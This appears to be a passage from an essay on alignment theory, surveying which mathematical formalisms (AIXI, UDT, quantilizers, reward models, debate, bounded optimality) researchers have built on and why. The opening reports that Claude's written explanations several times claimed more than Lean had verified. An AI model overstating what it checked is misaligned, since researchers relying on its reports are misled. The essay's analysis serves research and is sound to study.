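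*What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes two months its author and Anson Berns spent using AI models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, to study when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another. The inductors serve as a simple model of people deciding whether to trust an AI system. The author asked Claude to check every result in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and felt able to keep making progress, which hadn't been possible with earlier models. But several times, the written explanation claimed much more than Lean had verified. The author then spent weeks trying to understand the results, and couldn't say with confidence that the process was faster than working without AI. The inductor model also leaves out much of what makes the subject hard. For example, its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

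Other reports from agent foundations were less enthusiastic. In reply to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question posted in March 2026, one researcher wrote that language models worked best as an improved search engine. They could occasionally complete a technical proof from known facts but were almost always useless for anything new. When asked later about the newer Fable and Sol models, the researcher's colleague was still testing them and said only that they were better at what earlier models could already do.

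A proof system also needs a precise question, and many questions in this field are still vague. One example, from a commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, is what would follow if a program output something other than what it does. Somebody first has to decide which properties a good answer must have, and that takes philosophy. Another commenter, who had worked on such problems, doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts that matter. Levine is more hopeful. He reported that Claude and GPT generated over 100 pages of open problems while he was writing his survey of mathematics for AI safety, and he has published them for mathematicians to work on. It is too early to tell how many of them matter for alignment.

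Mathematicians are having a similar argument about their own subject. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems were only ever a by-product. Understanding matters even more in alignment theory, because people need to understand a result well enough to judge whether it describes the systems they are building.

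Proof checkers do little to catch the two failures Yudkowsky described. Lean will accept a correct theorem about agents that simulate their successors exactly, even though the hard part is missing. It will also accept a theorem that holds for every value of R, even if no one has said how to calculate R. Yudkowsky's warning sign for both was that the paper had been too easy to write, but AI systems now make almost any such paper easy to write.

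## Which properties make a formalism easier to build on?

A theorem can follow from its definitions even if nobody ever finds a use for them. Researchers and philosophers have suggested several properties that make a definition more likely to be used. Some concern the definition itself, and others concern what happens when people combine it with something else or can only implement it imperfectly.

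### Three standards for theories of intelligence

Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on joint AIXI, has proposed three standards for judging whether a theory of intelligence will be useful.

**The arbitrary choices in a definition shouldn't matter.** Turing machines are the best example. Their definition has to specify how many symbols the machine can write and whether its tape is endless in one direction or both, but every version can compute the same functions. Alex and Elizabeth, in a conversation about how fields settle on a framework, recall that mathematicians were looking for a definition of an "effective method", meaning a calculation that a person could carry out. They found Turing's definition convincing, and within a few years had proved that the rival definitions were either equivalent to it or narrower. If a formalism meets this standard, people should be able to combine their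 results, because the theorems are all about the same thing. Solomonoff's predictor meets it, since changing the universal machine adds only a bounded number of errors, but AIXI doesn't, since a bad choice of machine can make it do nothing.

**Experience should fill in whatever the designer leaves open.** Suppose one observer starts out expecting a coin to land heads 50% of the time, with the confidence of having seen 2 flips, and another expects 80%, with the confidence of having seen 10. After 1,000 more flips with 300 heads, their estimates are 30.0% and 30.5%, so their starting points hardly matter. Learning how to act is harder, because an agent that never randomises can't always close the gap to the best policy. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) showed that, for some ways of discounting future rewards, such an agent can at least make its average gap over time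 approach zero, but no computer can run the agent it describes.

**The theory should have a continuous relaxation**, a smoother version that gradient methods can train. These methods change a network's numbers a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the error, so a small change in the numbers has to make a small difference to the result. A quantilizer doesn't meet this requirement because an answer's probability jumps at the cut-off, whereas under a KL penalty it rises smoothly with the score. Wyeth isn't sure why continuous optimisation works so much better than searching through discrete options, but suggests that showing otherwise would merit a best-paper award at a machine learning conference.

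These standards overlap. Enough experience can correct a poor arbitrary choice, and gradient training is one way to learn from experience.

Wyeth considers MDPs much less elegant than AIXI and much more limited, but thinks they have probably been far more useful. One reason is that planning in an MDP can take far less computation. Suppose an agent has two actions, gets one of two observations after each, and plans 20 steps ahead. In AIXI's setting every history may matter, so the agent has to consider 4²⁰ of them, about a trillion. In an MDP with two states, the past doesn't matter once the agent knows the present state. The agent can therefore work backwards from the last step, evaluating two actions in two states at each of the 20 steps, for a total of 80 evaluations. MDP algorithms sometimes work tolerably even on tasks where the past still matters slightly, as in robotics.

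By the same standards, Wyeth expects little practical use from UDT and its relatives. UDT has several non-equivalent versions, and neither it nor logical induction has a known continuous relaxation. Wyeth admits that this view may be biased by a fear that alignment can't be solved in time if it depends on theories like these.

### Guarantees that combine

Different people build the parts of a large system, so a formalism is easier to build on if guarantees about the parts imply a guarantee about the whole. A result of this kind is called a composition theorem, and the standard example comes from outside alignment.

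Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. The analyst adds random noise to the result. The analysis has privacy loss ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If a second analysis has loss δ, the probability of any pair of results changes by a factor of at most

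e^ε × e^δ = e^(ε + δ)

In differential privacy, the privacy losses from separate analyses add up, so a statistics office can give a survey a total privacy budget of 1 and divide it among ten analyses at 0.1 each, even if ten teams design them separately. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census.

An older rule, k-anonymity, has no such theorem. It requires each published record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose two hospitals each publish a table that follows the rule, and you know that a neighbour attended both. The first table narrows the neighbour's diagnosis to flu or diabetes, and the second narrows it to diabetes or asthma. Together they reveal that the neighbour has diabetes, which neither table reveals alone.

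AI developers have a similar problem when they stack imperfect safeguards. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all fail on the same attacks. Testing each safeguard alone can't distinguish these cases, whereas the privacy theorem doesn't assume independence.

Quantilizers have a composition theorem of almost the same form. Quantilizing at q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so ln(1/q) corresponds to the privacy loss ε, and these losses add up over a series of steps. A privacy analyst can often get a useful answer at a loss of 0.1, but a quantilizer with that loss would have to keep the top 90% of actions, which is hardly optimising at all. At q = 0.1 the loss is 2.3 per step, which is why the bound on harm became so weak after ten steps. A composition theorem is therefore most useful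 if each part can do something worthwhile at a small loss.

### The best program for a given machine

An early attempt to build composition into the theory of intelligent agents came from Stuart Russell, later a co-author of the assistance game. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that AI had relied on a standard of perfect rationality that no machine could meet. They proposed to look for the best program that a particular machine can run, instead of the best action. For a machine M and a set of environments E, this is the program l that maximises

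V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of running l on M, including the effects of any delay. They called such a program bounded-optimal. Shannon's exhaustive chess search isn't, because it would lose every game on time. But only finitely many programs fit into a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must have the best expected tournament result, even if nobody knows which.

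Russell and Subramanian found such programs for a simple task in which a mail-sorting machine has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the machine has three reading procedures, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds.

| Procedure | Time needed | Value if it finishes | Chance of finishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
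| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Careful | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

The most accurate procedure isn't the best one to run. A machine can also run several procedures in a row and use the best answer it has when time runs out. In simulations with many more procedures, where letters arrived about six times a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure without using extra computing power.

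A slightly faster chip may make a different program optimal, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, modelled on how complexity theory ignores constant factors. A program meets it if, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, provided the environment is complex enough. They argue that this slack is essential for building on earlier results and for analysing algorithms that call other algorithms.

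The main example is a program for a machine with an unknown deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. A program designed for the true deadline would answer after some number of seconds, t.

1. One program in the series suits a deadline between t and 2t.
2. Because the deadlines double, running every program up to and including that one takes less than 4t.
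3. So a machine four times as fast finishes them all within t seconds, and has an answer at least as good as the rival's.

The result can be used to build larger programs. If one program's output feeds into another, the designer mainly has to decide how to divide the time between them, and a computer can work out the division quickly when the programs are connected in a simple enough tree.

Bounded optimality, unlike AIXI, is achievable by definition and comes with a way to combine parts. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths have used it to model how people think with limited time. Russell and Subramanian hoped it would become the foundation of AI, though they admitted it might not stand the test of time, and AI researchers didn't adopt it as one. Neural networks also turned out to be easier to train than to prove bounded-optimal. Wyeth objects that the best program for one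 computer may not even run on another, and the factor k allows for differences in speed but not for incompatibility. Russell and Subramanian's theorems also cover only agents that run a list of ready-made procedures on a series of separate decisions.

### When following more of the ideal makes things worse

If nobody can reach an ideal, people usually try to get close. This works best if a formalism can be approximated gracefully, meaning that a small departure from it does little harm and each improvement helps. Economists have known since 1956 that moving closer to an ideal doesn't always help.

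Suppose a team has 30 days to divide among a robot's world model, its planning and its sensors, and the robot's performance is the product of the days spent on each. The ideal split is 10 days each, for a score of 1,000. Now suppose a contract requires the team to spend twice as long on sensors as on the world model. The team can still spend equal time on planning and sensors, as in the ideal split.

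| Plan | World model | Planning | Sensors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Keep planning equal to sensors | 6 | 12 | 12 | 864 |
| Best under the contract | 6⅔ | 10 | 13⅓ | 889 |

The team does better by giving up the other part of the ideal too. This is an instance of Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's general theory of second best. At the ideal, the rate at which any two ingredients can replace each other without loss has to equal the rate at which the constraint lets you trade them. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one pair can't meet this condition, it is generally no longer desirable for the other pairs to meet it. They wrote about taxes and tariffs, but Wiens (2019) points out in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the proof covers any problem with the same mathematical form, and suggests the performance of algorithms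 as one application.

Wiens also explains why everyday analogies make the theorem seem less surprising than it is. In an example from Amartya Sen, a drinker prefers red wine to white, and white to a blend of the two, although the blend is more like red. Nobody finds this surprising, but the theorem is about cases where small changes make only small differences, so approximating the ideal seems safe.

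Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, thinks people read too much into the theorem of second best. He notes in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem is about ratios and doesn't show that the best achievable option is far from the ideal. The example supports this, since the best plan under the contract still gives planning its ideal 10 days and moves fewer days in total than the worse plan does. The theorem also depends on ingredients that interact. Schwarz finds it plausible that if the things we value simply add up, and more of each is always better, then the best achievable option is also the closest to the ideal.

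Economists disagree about what to do when they don't know how the ingredients interact. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, under quite general conditions, the best policy is then to follow the ideal's rules one at a time. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this because the effect of any single change depends on its context. The theorem is also easy to apply too broadly. Daoust (2024) agrees that its general conclusion matters for theories of rational belief but finds it unclear how the mathematics applies to them. It is also unclear how it applies to AI agents, whose parts are algorithms rather than quantities that a designer can trade off smoothly.

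The broad conclusion does fit several cases from alignment theory. An ideal agent remembers everything and updates on what it sees. The absent-minded driver can't remember, and if he updates anyway, by one disputed method, his expected payoff is 1 instead of 4/3. Maximising is ideal when the reward is perfect, but in the example with 1,000 plans and a faulty proxy, the maximiser did 1,000 times as much harm as the base policy. Veness and colleagues restricted AIXI's hypotheses so that it could run, then added random exploration, which AIXI doesn't have.

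A designer can avoid some of this guesswork with a theorem that bounds the loss for a given error. Richens and colleagues have such a theorem, in which their estimate of an agent's world model gets steadily worse as the agent's failure rate rises. Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run, so we can't use them to work out how much better a market is after a thousand days than after a hundred.

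### Fruitfulness and useful errors

Philosophers of science have discussed a similar question under the name "fruitfulness". In a 1973 lecture, Thomas Kuhn listed it among five features of a good theory, along with accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity. A fruitful theory, in Kuhn's sense, reveals new phenomena or unnoticed connections between known ones. Elizabeth similarly defines a paradigm as a single solution to problems that people had thought were separate, such as Newton's account of both a falling apple and the moon's orbit. Alex instead expects agent foundations to mature when somebody publishes a framework that everyone reads and immediately accepts, as happened with Shannon's theory of information. When Elizabeth asked whether the field was already reducing anyone's confusion, Alex said that wasn't the claim.

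Fruitfulness is a poor explanation if people can recognise it only afterwards. Saying that reward models spread because they were fruitful then only repeats that they spread. In 1976, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility, its record of suggesting successful extensions, from the untested promise it has at the start. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the atom had electrons moving in circles, and the comparison with planets practically suggested Arnold Sommerfeld's later extension to ellipses. McMullin thought that a long record of such extensions was evidence that a theory was roughly right about the world. But a researcher choosing what to work on next has only untested promise to go by.

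William Wimsatt's 1987 work on false models gives more practical guidance. One of his examples is an early genetics formula for crossovers, in which chromosomes exchange segments. The formula assumed that a crossover in one place has no effect on crossovers nearby. Suppose crossovers occur 10% of the time in each of two neighbouring stretches. If the assumption holds, both should occur together 1% of the time, or 100 times in 10,000. A geneticist who finds only 40 cases learns that the assumption is false and can use the shortfall to measure how strongly one crossover suppresses another, which is why the false model was useful.

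Wimsatt requires that people be able to trace a failure to a particular part of the model. The Bradley-Terry formula met this condition, since Christiano and colleagues could trace its trouble with careless raters to one assumption and correct only that. Debate met it too, since later authors could replace the unlimited debaters and keep the rest of the game. When UDT gives a strange answer, people often can't tell whether the fault lies in the prior, the treatment of false mathematical suppositions or their own intuitions about the case.

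### Scoring the cases

The table scores nine formalisms on these properties. The scores are rough judgements based on the results already described, and a specialist could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Formalism | Arbitrary choices don't matter | Learns what is left open | Gradients can train it | Guarantees combine | Approximates gracefully | Failures are traceable | Main later use |
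|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no | partly | partly | no | partly | yes | theorems |
| UDT | no | no | no | no | no | partly | research problems |
| Code-reading agents | yes | no | no | partly | yes | yes | theorems, experiments |
| Reward models | partly | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | chatbots |
| Assistance games | no | partly | partly | no | partly | partly | theorems, simulated assistants |
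| Quantilizers | yes | partly | no | yes | yes | yes | a few theorems |
| KL penalty | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | chatbots |
| Debate | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | theorems, experiments |
| Logical induction | yes | yes | no | no | no | partly | theorems |

Quantilizers are the clearest exception to the pattern. They score best, but few people have built on them. They lack little except a version that can be trained by gradient descent. The KL penalty has such a version, and it has been used where quantilizers might have been.

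AIXI is an exception in the other direction. It has only one clear "yes", but researchers have been proving theorems about it for a quarter of a century. Many of those theorems are about its faults, and proving that a definition fails requires it to be precise, but not robust or computable. Assistance games have no clear "yes", but the off-switch game alone led to at least four further papers.

Reward models are easy to combine with other parts because they have a simple interface, a single number. But unlike differential privacy, which also has a simple interface, they have no composition theorem to guarantee that the combination works well. A reward model that is 90% accurate, combined with a good reinforcement learning algorithm, is not guaranteed to produce a good chatbot. Because of over-optimisation, the result can even get worse as the algorithm gets better.

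### Counting later work

Counting what researchers have produced is a less subjective check. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey from Arb Research, sorts recent papers and posts by research agenda. Its 2025 edition covers the year to the end of November 2025. The counts for agent foundations, the learning-theoretic agenda and tiling agents are on the *Theory* page, and the rest are elsewhere in the survey.

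| Agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment, mostly the training of chatbots after their first phase | 18 |
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, including infra-Bayesianism | 6 |
| Debate | 6 |
| Assistance games | 5 |
| Mild optimisation, meaning systems that settle for good enough | 4 |
| Tiling agents | 4 |

The more abstract agendas do well on these figures. Agent foundations had more outputs than debate or assistance games, and the learning-theoretic agenda had as many as debate.

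The comparison changes if we count people. The survey estimates that over 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, the category that includes most uses of reward models and KL penalties. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on training strong models with weaker supervisors, and the survey lists 4 outputs for them. That is at least one output for every five people, compared with one for every 28 in iterative alignment. The difference probably reflects publishing more than productivity, since company staff mainly produce models and theorists produce little besides papers.

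The counts are also too rough for a difference as small as 6 against 5 to mean anything. According to its *Methodology* page, the survey includes about 700 of the more than 2,000 links collected, the selection favours work that is easy to write up as a paper, and an omission is not strong evidence against a paper's relevance. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own section in the survey, reported that three outputs listed there had working links but made-up titles.

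The much larger difference in staff has an obvious commercial explanation. Companies need chatbots that people want to use, and would employ someone to train them whatever mathematics was available. This work continued even as DPO dropped the separate reward model and DAPO dropped the KL penalty. So the 500 people are evidence of demand for well-behaved chatbots, but only weak evidence about any one formula.

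Computing power and language models affect the scores as well as the counts. The 2018 debate experiment used pixels because no model could argue well in English. The KL penalty became easy to compute for text because language models already calculate the probability of every token. Even the score for "gradients can train it" partly reflects current AI software and chips, most of which are designed for gradient training. A formalism's success can also create the property that seems to explain it. Rafailov and colleagues had a reason to look for DPO's shortcut because so many people were already using the KL penalty. Assistance games would have scored "no" for gradient training at any realistic size before the work of Laidlaw and colleagues.

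Another problem is that the cases were chosen after the fact. In the table, gradients can fully train three of the nine formalisms, including both of those used in chatbots. Three formalisms picked at random would have a 1 in 12 chance of including both. But the table has six properties. If each belonged to three formalisms at random, the chance that at least one property would cover both chatbot formalisms is 1 − (11/12)⁶, or about 41%. The two successes also aren't independent, since they spread as parts of the same recipe.

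Comparing FairBot, quantilizers, logical induction and functional decision theory avoids the commercial problem, because all four came from MIRI or people close to it between 2014 and 2017 and none was tied to a commercial product. FairBot has led to the most varied later work, including new theorems, programs that always finish and tournaments between language models, while functional decision theory has led to almost no mathematics. FairBot works across programming languages and has versions that need only limited computation, but nobody has a rule for calculating what functional decision theory recommends in a new problem. This suggests that robust definitions and graceful approximation help even without a commercial incentive. They aren't enough on their own, though, because quantilizers have both properties and have led to less varied work than FairBot.

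A fairer test would score new formalisms before anyone knows how they will turn out. Wyeth has in effect done this by predicting that UDT and similar theories will do worse in practice than theories that simply choose the best action. Wyeth also suggests, as a rule for researchers, that decision theory from five years ago should typically be a machine learning conference paper today. Reward models would have met this standard easily, since they worked in their first paper. Debate would have met it too, since people were testing it on long reading passages by 2022. Assistance games would have failed, because after five years researchers were still studying small grids with about ten goals, and the Minecraft assistant came four years later.
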